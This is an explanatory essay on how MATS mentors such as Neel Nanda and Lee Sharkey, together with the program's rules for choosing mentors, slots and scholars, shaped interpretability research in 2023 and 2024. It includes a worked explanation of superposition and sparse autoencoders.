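# How mentors shaped interpretability projects in the MATS program, 2023 to 2024

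## The MATS program and the interpretability methods its scholars studied

MATS is a research training program in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Twice a year, it brings newcomers to Berkeley, California, for about ten weeks of full-time research under senior researchers, and some continue for months afterwards. It started in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In 2023 and 2024, MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, the name used in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's alumni survey. By November 2024, MATS counted 344 scholars and 69 mentors since its founding.

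In 2023 and 2024, many MATS scholars worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models, and much of their work focused on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. A few mentors supervised a large share of this work. It is harder to tell whether they also chose the projects, because a mentor can influence a scholar's topic at several points, some well before the research begins.

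### Mentors, streams and phases

A mentor is an established researcher, usually employed by an AI company, a university or a non-profit, who supervises a few newcomers. MATS now calls these newcomers fellows, but at the time it called them scholars. A mentor or team of mentors and the scholars they pick form a stream. Candidates fill in a general form and then apply to particular mentors. MATS told applicants for Winter 2024-25 that each mentor reviews applications independently. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a Summer 2024 applicant who had 40 mentors to choose from, received interview invitations from twelve and offers from five, and later learned that this was unusual. The number of scholars a mentor can take depends partly on how many funded places, called slots, MATS gives that mentor.

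The program has three phases. The training phase is remote and comes before the move to Berkeley. In Summer 2023 it was open to every stream and lasted most of June, with a general course on AI alignment and, in many streams, a reading list from the mentor. The following winter, only Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, kept it. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the program's own evaluation of that cohort by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, Nanda admitted 30 people, who watched him do research live, heard his lectures, met in reading groups and programmed in pairs. They then did a two-week research sprint in pairs, which was the main basis for his decision about who would continue. Ten did, and the successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects in Berkeley.

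The research phase is the main program. Scholars meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Halfway through, they hand in a research plan in which they must name a danger from AI, explain how their research would reduce it, and lay out the steps. At the end, they give a ten-minute talk. Since the winter of 2023-24, MATS has also employed research managers, who check in with scholars each week and report to the mentors. According to MATS's *Program Overview* for Summer 2024, these managers help to "scope out and structure research direction," so they, as well as the mentor, can influence a project as it takes form.

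Scholars can apply for an extension phase of about four months, which most of the winter 2023-24 group spent in London. The MATS executive team decides whom to accept based on the mentor's endorsement, the grade of the research plan and whether the scholar has found outside funding.

| Cohort | Research phase | Scholars | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 July to 1 September 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 |
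| Winter 2023-24 | 8 January to 15 March 2024 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | 17 June to 23 August 2024 | about 90 | 40 | – |
| Winter 2024-25 | 6 January to 14 March 2025 | 77 | 38 | – |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. For Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues give 20 mentors in their summary but then name 23, seven returning and sixteen new. A later MATS page on the cohort also gives 20. The lower figure may count co-mentors as one, as MATS did in some of its statistics a year later, so 23 is the safer count of people. The Summer 2024 figures come from MATS's *Adam Karvonen*, a profile of one alumnus with a short description of his cohort. For Winter 2024-25, 77 was still provisional when MATS published it, and 38 is the sum of the accepted mentors in its five research tracks.

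The closest available applicant count for the last two cohorts combines them. While MATS was planning its summer 2024 cohort, 1,331 people had applied for that program or the next. Most had presumably applied for the summer, since the regular winter round didn't open until September. The figure may include people who completed only the first form of a two-stage application, so it's risky to compare it with 461 and 429 and conclude that demand tripled.

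### The interpretability mentors

Four mentors recur in the interpretability work of these cohorts. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Lee Sharkey worked at Apollo Research, a London organization that MATS alumni helped to found, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked at FAR AI, a non-profit research institute. These affiliations come from the mentor list on the MATS home page in November 2024.

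Nanda and Sharkey had both mentored before the winter of 2023-24 and returned for it. Garriga-Alonso joined that winter. Conmy was not among that winter's 23 mentors, but by October 2024 he and Nanda were running a training phase together. The streams differed a good deal in size. Nanda supervised ten of the 63 scholars in the winter 2023-24 cohort, so his habits as a mentor affect the cohort's totals more than those of a mentor with one or two scholars.

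All four also co-wrote a review of their field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which shows how they understood their work. Mechanistic interpretability, their branch of the field, is the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out what computations it performs. The review compares this to taking apart an engine. The researcher splits the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. The computations can be strange. For example, one small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, a method no person would choose for the task, and researchers understood this only after the fact.

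### Superposition

The first difficulty is splitting a network into parts that can be interpreted. A network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. The obvious parts to study are single neurons, each of which supplies one number in the list. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that fires on both legal phrases and Korean text, for example, has no single meaning. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the components that move information between words, have the same problem.

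In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. If a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, a layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can fit far more if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

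A layer with two neurons can represent three features if each feature is an arrow of length one and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation is its arrow. The dot product of the activation with each feature's arrow measures how strongly that feature is present. This gives 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the other two, and setting negative numbers to zero gives the right answer. When two features are present together, the activation is the sum of their arrows, and the same procedure gives ½ for each instead of 1. So the scheme works when features are rare, but it underestimates their strength when they occur together. Each neuron also helps represent more than one feature, which is why it appears polysemantic.

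### The sparse autoencoder

Unlike in the example, nobody knows the arrows in a real network. One way to look for them is to train a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers run a large amount of text through the model they want to understand, record the activations at one place in it, and train the SAE on those recordings without changing the model.

Call one recorded activation x, a list of n numbers. The SAE handles it in two steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a constant b, producing a longer list of m numbers. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero:

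f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Most should be zero for any given x. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents that are left:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the model's activation space, so the rebuilt x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each weighted by how strongly its latent fired, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the recordings:

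L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The researcher picks its weight, λ. Researchers usually hold each column of D at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and stretching the columns to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

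The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. They sum to zero, so the first arrow also equals (1 + t) times itself plus t times each of the others, for any t ≥ 0. All these combinations reconstruct the activation with zero error, but the penalty is λ(1 + 3t), which is smallest when t is zero and only the correct latent is active.

Even when the dictionary already contains the right direction, the sparsity penalty makes the latent's activation slightly too low. For a single feature present at strength 1, the loss is lowest when the activation is 1 − λ/2. A heavier penalty gives cleaner latents but a less accurate reconstruction. The pressure to use few latents also contributes to feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. Researchers must also choose the dictionary size, m, because the loss doesn't show how many features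 the model has.

After training, researchers still have to work out what each latent means, typically by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Latents are products of the training procedure and may not match features the model actually uses. Several MATS projects tried to determine whether they do.

### "Towards Monosemanticity" and what followed

Sharkey, with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, had already proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition in December 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues at Anthropic in October 2023, made the method popular. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model, including latents for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew script. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The method was fairly simple and worked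 on a real language model, and small SAEs needed so little compute that people could train them without a company's computers. The paper left open whether the method would work on bigger models and other layers, and a newcomer could investigate part of that question in ten weeks.

Nanda's MATS training phase opened on 20 November 2023, less than two months after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published. The reading group's papers included *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the lecture topics included SAEs.

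Several papers that MATS lists for the winter 2023-24 cohort change one part of the method. Jordan Taylor, a scholar, worked with Sharkey and two others on end-to-end SAEs. They worried that an ordinary SAE might pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. So instead of comparing x with x̂, they compared the model's final predictions with and without the SAE's copy inserted. They found that the new version explained more of the model's performance with fewer features. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, working with Nanda, studied transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input instead of copying the activations at a single point. This lets researchers trace a computation through the layer. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

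Garriga-Alonso's co-authored papers from the same winter covered other topics. He and the scholar Niels uit de Bos tested three published circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly carry out one task inside a model. They looked for the inputs on which each circuit and the model disagreed most. Two of the three circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary examples of the task. Author lists don't show who had the idea for a paper, and a scholar's topic can resemble a mentor's for more than one reason, so the papers don't establish that scholars simply worked on whatever their mentor worked on.

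### Four ways to set a project

The simplest way for a mentor to shape a project is to assign the topic and have the scholar carry it out. Rocket and colleagues report that some mentors did this in the winter of 2023-24, but that the most common arrangement was looser, with mentors who "shaped" the research. Where a mentor did assign a project, there would ideally be some evidence of the idea from before the scholar arrived.

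Other mentors let scholars choose their projects within limits. The mentors from New York University's Alignment Research Group told applicants that they could choose from a list of projects at the start of the program, or propose their own if it suited a mentor's interests.

Mentors can also shape projects through their choice of scholars. A mentor who picks people already interested in interpretability will get interpretability projects, even if the scholars choose their own topics. Adam Karvonen had done independent interpretability research, including a study of a chess-playing language model, before he joined Nanda's stream in Summer 2024 and worked on ways to evaluate SAEs. His interest in the field is therefore hard to credit to Nanda alone, but his earlier work doesn't show where the idea for the SAE project came from.

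Mentors can also influence projects through teaching. A mentor can introduce a method before anyone has picked a topic, and people tend to pick from what they have just learned to do. Nanda's training phase included lectures on SAEs before the sprint, which then served as the entrance test, so teaching and admission are difficult to separate in his stream. Nanda could have had a large part in a scholar's choice of topic even if the scholar could truthfully say that nobody had told them what to work on.

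## How the program's rules divided the choice of research

MATS chose the mentors for each cohort and decided how many scholars each could take. The mentors then chose their scholars, and together they settled on projects within the mentor's stream. So MATS and the mentor had already narrowed the range of likely topics before any scholar proposed one.

Rocket and colleagues call this a "mentor-centric approach" and give two reasons for it. One is that the number of scholars MATS could support depended on its funding, and so partly on what funders thought of the mentors. The main reason is that MATS considered mentors the best judges of who could contribute to "their research projects." That wording implies that the projects belonged to the mentors, but MATS wrote that scholars in the following winter's cohort often chose their projects.

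### Choosing the mentors

For the winter of 2023-24, would-be mentors sent in an expression of interest, and the MATS Executive, the program's leadership, chose among them. Rocket and colleagues list six questions that it mainly considered:

- How much would more work on this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- How much could the field learn from trying the agenda, and might it lead to a new paradigm if the field needs one?
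- How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
- What would the person do without support from MATS?
- How would supporting the person and their scholars affect ideas and talent across AI safety?

The question about experts was new that winter. MATS had used the other five the previous summer.

The question about AI safety as a whole came from a worry about MATS's size. Rocket and colleagues feared that if MATS backed too many mentors with one style of research, it might "unintentionally steer" the field. Each cohort had about 60 scholars, equal to about 12% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers, and MATS ran two cohorts a year. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since some scholars already did safety research and others would later leave it. The worry makes sense only if the choice of mentors largely determines what kind of research scholars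 do, which MATS evidently believed.

The executive therefore judged mentors as a group. It valued a mentor less if others were already doing similar work, and more if the mentor's work complemented theirs. MATS wanted a range of agendas in case some failed, but not in equal proportions. One reader complained that the Summer 2023 projects leaned too heavily towards evaluations and interpretability. MATS replied that it was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on AI built with roughly today's methods, and that most of its research should be of that kind. It supported more speculative agendas as a hedge and for what the field might learn from them. Mechanistic interpretability fit the preference for prosaic work because it involves experiments on existing networks. MATS added that its funders' preferences also had some effect on its choice of mentors.

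### Dividing up the slots

In the winter of 2023-24, MATS couldn't afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. The executive divided the slots by marginal value, the benefit of giving a particular mentor one more scholar, up to a maximum that each mentor had named. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor might get four slots before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

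A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose an experienced mentor's first eight scholars are worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, because the mentor has less time for each additional one. A new mentor wants one scholar, worth 6 points. If MATS can pay for only four scholars, all four go to the experienced mentor. If it can pay for a fifth, that scholar goes to the new mentor. The experienced mentor gets an eighth scholar only if MATS can pay for nine.

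MATS published no scores of this kind. It wrote only that the division of the Summer 2023 cohort followed the executive's "sense of marginal value." Outsiders therefore can't easily tell why a stream like Nanda's was large. The executive may have rated him unusually highly, or he may have been willing to take more people than other mentors.

Mentors had good reason to name a maximum number of scholars. In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of them said that another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Most mentors got fewer scholars than their maximum, so MATS's budget was the tighter limit for most streams. Some mentors reached their maximum, and two exceeded it.

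MATS influenced the mix of research most directly through how it divided slots among mentors. A scholar normally works in the mentor's field, so moving a slot from an interpretability mentor to an evaluations mentor changes what one person studies, no matter who picks the exact topic. In the discussion under the winter report, Nanda said that anyone judging how MATS used its resources should count scholars rather than mentors.

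### Choosing the scholars

Mentors had much more freedom in choosing their scholars. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until central review began in the summer of 2026, according to an analysis MATS made of its own selection data (MATS, 2026). Even then, the streams ranked the applicants who reached the final stage, and Nanda ran a separate process in parallel.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how a mentor's choice became an offer in Summer 2024. After the interviews, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list of candidates. MATS decided how many slots the mentor had and invited people from the top of the list until it had filled them, going further down if someone declined.

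Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% in Winter 2023-24, according to Rocket and colleagues, and from 0% to 31% in Summer 2023, according to MATS. The mentor with the 0% rate found none of the applications good enough, which shows that a mentor could refuse everyone who applied. The other rates are weaker evidence of how mentors used their freedom. A mentor might accept 2.6% of applicants because of high standards, but also because many people applied or because MATS had allotted only one or two slots.

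MATS had some influence on how mentors chose applicants, but the mentors made the final choice. For the winter of 2023-24, MATS paid a testing company, CodeSignal, to measure applicants' programming skills, although it could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But mentors could disregard the results. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, then said in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. When another mentor reported knowing one of the applicants, MATS asked that mentor to follow a more rigorous procedure. The mentor scored everyone in a spreadsheet and found it "kind of a pain."

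Applicants also had some power, since they decided which mentors to apply to. Someone who already wanted to work on sparse autoencoders could apply to a mentor who worked on them, and a candidate with several offers could choose between mentors. When a scholar and a mentor shared an interest, either may have chosen the other because of it.

### Settling the project

MATS largely left the choice of topic to the streams. It had each mentor write a statement for applicants about their priorities, style and expectations. Mentors could use this statement to explain how they would choose projects, as New York University's mentors did.

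MATS formally checked projects through the research plan. In the winter of 2023-24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for describing the danger from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. The median grade was 76. Because the grade could affect admission to the extension phase, scholars had a reason to prefer topics they could defend on these criteria. But the plan was due about five weeks into the research phase, when most projects were presumably under way, and a scholar in any field could earn a good grade by making a good case. The plan probably affected how scholars justified their projects more than which projects they chose.

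Rules like these establish who had the authority to make a decision, but not how they used it. A mentor could have assigned every topic, or never suggested one, and still followed MATS's rules. Mentors did have a motive to assign topics from their own agendas, because Rocket and colleagues offered research assistance as one of the benefits of mentoring. But after the program, far fewer mentors said that it had advanced their agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than scholars could do in ten weeks. The disappointment could mean that scholars chose their own topics, or that they worked on what their mentors wanted but didn't get far enough.

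### The chain of trust

By Winter 2024-25, MATS had 87 mentor applicants, who wanted 223 scholars between them, but it expected to accept only 80 scholars. It set up what it called a "chain of trust" instead of leaving the choice to its executive. MATS chose advisors, the advisors chose mentors, the mentors chose scholars, and the scholars "often select specific research projects." MATS kept "input and oversight" throughout. It said it did this because its staff weren't experts in every branch of AI safety and because it wanted potential funders and collaborators to be able to trust its decisions. The remark about scholars choosing projects is therefore part of a case for the program, and MATS didn't say how many scholars had done so.

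To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. Six of the 12 worked on interpretability, five of them on mechanistic interpretability, though most advisors named more than one field. The advisors mainly rated applicants in areas they knew. For each applicant, they could give a rating from 1 to 10, their confidence in it, and a minimum and an ideal number of scholars. They also had to declare any conflict of interest. The median applicant had ratings from four advisors.

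MATS chose mentors mainly by their average ratings from advisors, taking account of confidence and conflicts. It generally accepted applicants who scored 7 or more. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors as a group might be biased. It set these cut-offs partly to get about 80 scholars. Advisors' ratings and recommendations also influenced the number of slots. For returning mentors, MATS also considered ratings from research managers and former scholars.

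The new system left MATS a good deal of discretion. MATS chose among the applicants in the middle band and accepted one latecomer because they were very prominent in the field. When some mentors took fewer scholars than they had been offered, MATS gave more scholars to other mentors and brought in people from the waiting list.

| Research track | Applicants to mentor | Accepted mentors | Accepted, as share of applicants | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
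|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

The counts come from MATS, and the shares and averages are calculated from them. The applicants in the five tracks add up to 86, one short of the total. Interpretability attracted the most applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate, even though half the advisors worked in the field. If those advisors favored their own kind of research, it didn't show in the number of mentors, although MATS's adjustments for variety could have hidden it. The accepted interpretability mentors had the largest streams on average, so the field's share of scholars fell less than its share of mentors.

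At first, MATS published only the advisors' fields and types of organization. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody could judge the process from such totals. He said that knowing an advisor had worked at a large AI company, for example, revealed very little. He wanted MATS to give more detail or, preferably, name the advisors, so that particular people would be accountable. MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let them be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. Habryka answered that anonymous peer review was a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested naming the advisors who agreed.

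MATS later did roughly that. It named 10 of the 12 advisors and said the other two had asked not to be named. The list included Nanda and Sharkey, which showed that two of the main interpretability mentors had also helped to choose mentors. The totals had not shown this. Without the individual ratings, however, nobody outside MATS could check how either had used that influence.

MATS said that it disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. Declaring conflicts can't do much about advisors' research preferences, however. An advisor who believes in one approach to interpretability may in good faith rate others who share it more highly, and each rating matters a lot when an applicant receives only about four. If one advisor of four gives a 9 instead of a 6, the average rises by 0.75, enough to move an applicant from 6.5 to 7.25, above the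 upper cut-off. Nanda and Sharkey could therefore have affected interpretability research outside their own streams, though there is no public evidence that either of them changed a decision.

### Did MATS or the supply of mentors decide the mix?

Readers of the winter 2023-24 report argued about how much control MATS had, months before it published its account of the advisors. In a survey in the report, the three organizations scholars most wanted to see at a career fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, explained that many scholars worked on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, replied that this was not an independent explanation, because MATS chose the mentors and the scholars and so had a lot of influence over what the scholars were interested in. He thought MATS had too much interpretability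 and too little governance, and pointed to the ERA fellowship, where two-thirds of the fellows would work on governance.

Kidd answered that MATS couldn't find the mentors. In the winter of 2022-23 it had supported two governance researchers, but neither took scholars beyond the training program. For Summer 2023 it approached seven more, and one was interested. Another attempt the next winter had little success. For the two cohorts after that, MATS wrote to 25 researchers, asked them to pass the message on, and heard from seven who were interested. Kidd suspected that ERA and similar programs had already taken up much of the available talent, and that some governance researchers didn't want to be associated with MATS's part of the AI safety community.

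Akash was right that a cohort's interests depend on the selection process, but selecting people with an interest doesn't create it. Kidd said that interpretability was the most popular area among 1,331 applicants to the next two cohorts, before MATS or its mentors had accepted any of them. Those applicants weren't a neutral sample, because a program known for its interpretability mentors attracts people who want to work with them. Even so, many scholars were probably interested in interpretability before they arrived. Akash also gave MATS too direct a role in choosing scholars. Mentors chose them, so MATS influenced who got in mostly through which mentors it picked and how many slots it gave them.

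The 2023 figures support Kidd's account well. That summer, MATS accepted 15 of the people who offered to mentor and turned down only about two, so its leaders could hardly have chosen a very different mix. By Winter 2024-25, MATS had a real choice. Fifteen people applied as governance mentors and MATS accepted six, who received eight scholars in all. Some of the other nine may have had poor ratings, so good governance mentors may still have been scarce.

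A shortage of governance mentors also can't explain how MATS divided slots among its existing technical mentors. In the winter of 2023-24, when 44% of scholars' research was on interpretability, most mentors had fewer scholars than they were willing to take. MATS could therefore have moved some slots from interpretability to other technical fields without recruiting more mentors. Rocket and colleagues planned a similar shift for the next cohort, by changing both the choice of mentors and the allocation of scholars, and Kidd gave a target of 35% for interpretability. He said the target reflected the available mentors as well as MATS's priorities, but MATS could set a target only because it had some control over the mix of research.

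MATS controlled only the choice of fields and mentors. Giving Nanda ten slots made it very likely that ten people would work on mechanistic interpretability, but it didn't commit any of them to sparse autoencoders. Nanda and his scholars could still have chosen to study circuits or something else.

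## What mentors said they wanted from applicants

Mentors could describe the research they hoped to supervise before anyone applied to their streams. Nanda, Sharkey, Conmy and Garriga-Alonso each wrote a statement for MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a web page for prospective scholars. Applicants who read it knew something about a mentor's tastes before they proposed anything, so mentors may have influenced even the projects that scholars thought up alone.

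The statements are hard to date because MATS revised the page several times and mentors reused old passages. Sharkey cites papers from autumn 2023 as recent progress, so he probably wrote most of his statement for the Winter 2023-24 cohort. Conmy wasn't yet a mentor that winter, so his statement is probably from 2024. Garriga-Alonso describes what his scholars did in 2024, so he was addressing a later group. Nanda's list of criteria has no clear date, but MATS quoted his application task in its report on Winter 2023-24.

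### Nanda's criteria and application task

Nanda listed six qualities. He was interested both in people who were adequate in all of them and in people who excelled at one:

- **Empirical truth-seeking:** running experiments on a model and reasoning openly about what the results imply.
- **Practicality:** writing code and trying things out. Nanda thought newcomers often spent too much time reading papers.
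- **Skepticism:** looking for other explanations of a result. He much preferred a small, rigorous claim to a bold one with weak support.
- **Agency and creativity:** getting unstuck without help and coming up with good experiments, ideally ones that hadn't occurred to him.
- **Intuitive reasoning:** having some sense of what a model can do and how it might do it.
- **Enthusiasm and curiosity:** he gave this little weight, because it is easy to fake.

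He also wanted people who could explain their findings clearly. They didn't need experience in interpretability, machine learning or research, and he would try to allow for differences in what applicants already knew. He had accepted people who knew little mathematics and learned enough as they went.

Nanda didn't mention sparse autoencoders in the statement, and an applicant could show all six qualities without ever training one. But he also wanted scholars with "shared research taste," who were excited about the same kinds of research questions as he was. He called this criterion fuzzy and hard to define, advised applicants not to optimize for it, and said he mentioned it only to be transparent.

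That advice may have kept some people from feigning an interest, but those who really shared his interests still had an advantage. It's unclear how large, because Nanda didn't say how much weight he gave the criterion. He also didn't list the questions that excited him, though he did in a later call for applicants, *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited about*. Applicants in 2023 had to infer his taste from his papers, videos and blog posts.

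For Winter 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and then report their progress, with a 16-hour limit to keep the test fair. He later raised these figures to about 12 and 20 hours in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. The task suits his criteria because a short piece of research shows an applicant's practicality and skepticism better than a résumé does.

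The task also meant that applicants were working on a particular problem before Nanda accepted them. The deadline was 10 November 2023, about a month after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, so they could have tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the task didn't specifically encourage it. The task favored problems on which a beginner could get a result in a day or two, which in interpretability usually means problems that can be studied with small models and published code.

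### The ideas Nanda had for his scholars

Nanda expected to give his scholars some guidance. In his statement he told applicants that newcomers could soon do original research, "especially with me to tell you what to prioritise!" In an August 2023 interview on the podcast The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called himself a fairly but not extremely hands-off mentor. He spent about two hours a week on each project, suggested experiments and helped when people were stuck. He thought his scholars did most of the work on their own.

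In the same interview, Nanda described the origins of a paper by Bilal Chughtai, one of his early scholars. Nanda had worked out how a small network does modular addition, but he couldn't explain how similar networks learn to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects). He brought up the puzzle at a party. Two guests suspected that the answer involved representation theory, which uses matrices to describe such operations, and one of them later sent him a draft of the algorithm. Chughtai's paper then studied the question for many kinds of operation. When other researchers disputed the algorithm, Nanda left Chughtai to find out whether they were right.

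Nanda was looking for projects again in late 2023, when he debated the value of his field with several skeptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* He hoped the discussion would produce concrete projects, "especially things I could give to my new army of MATS scholars!" The few he already had in mind started from a practical problem, such as why a model refuses some requests or makes things up. A scholar would use interpretability to understand the behavior and then, ideally, use what they learned to change it. One skeptic suggested that his scholars find out what a large model does better than a small one on some task, and use the explanation to close most of the gap.

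Nanda intended to hand out ideas that winter, but the ones he described were about particular model behaviors, and none required an SAE. He had some hope for SAEs, because much of the apparent mess inside models might come from superposition, which a very good SAE could clear up. He also said he would be surprised if an SAE reached the precision the skeptics were asking for. A reader of the debate would not have guessed that SAEs would soon take up so much of his scholars' time. If Nanda led them to the method, he probably did so more through his teaching than through the ideas he handed out.

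### From 30 trainees to 10 scholars

Besides the 30 trainees competing for places in Berkeley, Nanda's training phase that winter included 14 auditors, who knew that they couldn't continue. The first three weeks consisted of teaching, which MATS described in its report on the winter. Nanda lectured on the core techniques of mechanistic interpretability as well as on SAEs. In the reading group, trainees discussed *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and two papers on circuits:

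- *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, on how to break a language model down into the algorithms it carries out. Nanda was one of its authors, and he told The Inside View that it was the best paper he had been part of.
- A study of indirect object identification, which traces how a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary."

Nanda was the main source of trainees' techniques, their examples of good research and their sense of which problems were still open, though they also brainstormed open problems with him and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. His influence at this stage was at least as strong in earlier cohorts. He told The Inside View that scholars spent much of their first month working through his own guide to the field.

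After the two-week sprint, ten of the 30 went on to the research phase, a third compared with nearly half (nine of 19) the previous summer. Because successful pairs kept their sprint projects, a pair that settled on a topic in early December could still be working on it in March, or in July if they stayed for the extension phase.

A procedure like this can concentrate research on a few topics even if the mentor never assigns any. People are especially drawn to newly learned methods when they have only two weeks to produce something impressive. SAEs suited such short projects because trainees could apply a published method to a part of a model where nobody had tried it. For example, in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a MATS trainee used a two-week sprint to apply the set-up of *Towards Monosemanticity* to a different part of the model.

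Selection can strengthen the tendency. Suppose that six of 15 pairs work on SAEs and nine on other topics, and that five pairs will go through. If the topic makes no difference, two of the five will be SAE pairs on average. If an SAE pair is twice as likely to succeed as any other, the average rises to 2.9, and SAEs would account for 40% of the sprint projects but 57% of the projects in Berkeley. This could happen without any bias on Nanda's part, because a new method may give more striking results in two weeks than an older one whose easy problems people have already solved. He was also lecturing on SAEs at the time, and if he was excited about them, his stated preference for scholars who shared his taste would also favor SAE pairs.

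Applicants also faced pressure to avoid the popular topic. Nanda valued experiments he hadn't thought of, so a pair might have hoped to stand out by choosing something else. He also wanted skeptics, and SAEs offer many chances to be fooled by latents that seem meaningful. To find out which pressure was stronger, we would have to compare the topics of the ten who went on with those of the twenty who didn't, but MATS reported only how many people were in each group.

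### Sharkey's required proposal

Sharkey required applicants to write a project proposal and based part of his selection on it. He believed mentoring works best when scholars are driven to pursue their projects, and that this often, though not always, means they chose the direction themselves. Of the four mentors, he gave the clearest account of how a project should begin and published the longest list of ideas.

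Sharkey said that until recently he had mostly wanted to supervise "fundamental" research, meaning work on the methods of interpretability. He now thought the methods had advanced enough for him to be equally open to applied research on important networks, particularly if it used sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. As evidence of progress, he cited *Towards Monosemanticity* and a 2023 paper on SAEs by Cunningham and colleagues, which had come out of a collaboration in an earlier round of MATS. Research by previous scholars was thus shaping what he wanted from the next ones.

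His list contained nine ideas, six of which explicitly involved sparse dictionary learning:

- interpreting its features in audio models, or in others that handle more than text;
- applying it to an image-recognition network such as AlexNet, to help complete an older effort to understand one such network in full;
- finding out whether the network actually uses the features that the method finds;
- studying how gated linear units, a type of layer found in models such as Llama 2, transform those features;
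- training a small model with bilinear layers, a variant simple enough to describe with an exact formula, and relating its features to the formula;
- asking what a feature is, and what researchers assume when they use the word.

A seventh idea relied on SAEs without naming them. *Towards Monosemanticity* had described groups of features that work together like a simple machine, and the idea was to automate the search for them. The remaining two ideas concerned RMSNorm, a way of rescaling a model's activations, and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Sharkey claimed no expertise in singular learning theory and warned that choosing him for such a project would be "high risk." He was slightly less likely to accept someone who proposed one, unless he felt able to supervise it.

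At least one of the six questions resembles a project from that winter. Jordan Taylor worked with Sharkey on end-to-end SAEs, which were a response to the worry that SAEs find features the network doesn't use. If the list dates from the autumn of 2023, Sharkey had published the question before Taylor arrived. In that case, Sharkey probably supplied the problem, but a careful reader of *Towards Monosemanticity* could have had the same worry.

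Applicants didn't have to choose from the list. Sharkey encouraged them to devise their own projects if they were inclined to, and predicted that this would have a neutral effect on their chances. An original proposal would help because he was most excited by people who could generate good research directions and pursue them independently. But it would also hurt, because he expected most people to be worse than he was at coming up with directions that interested him in particular.

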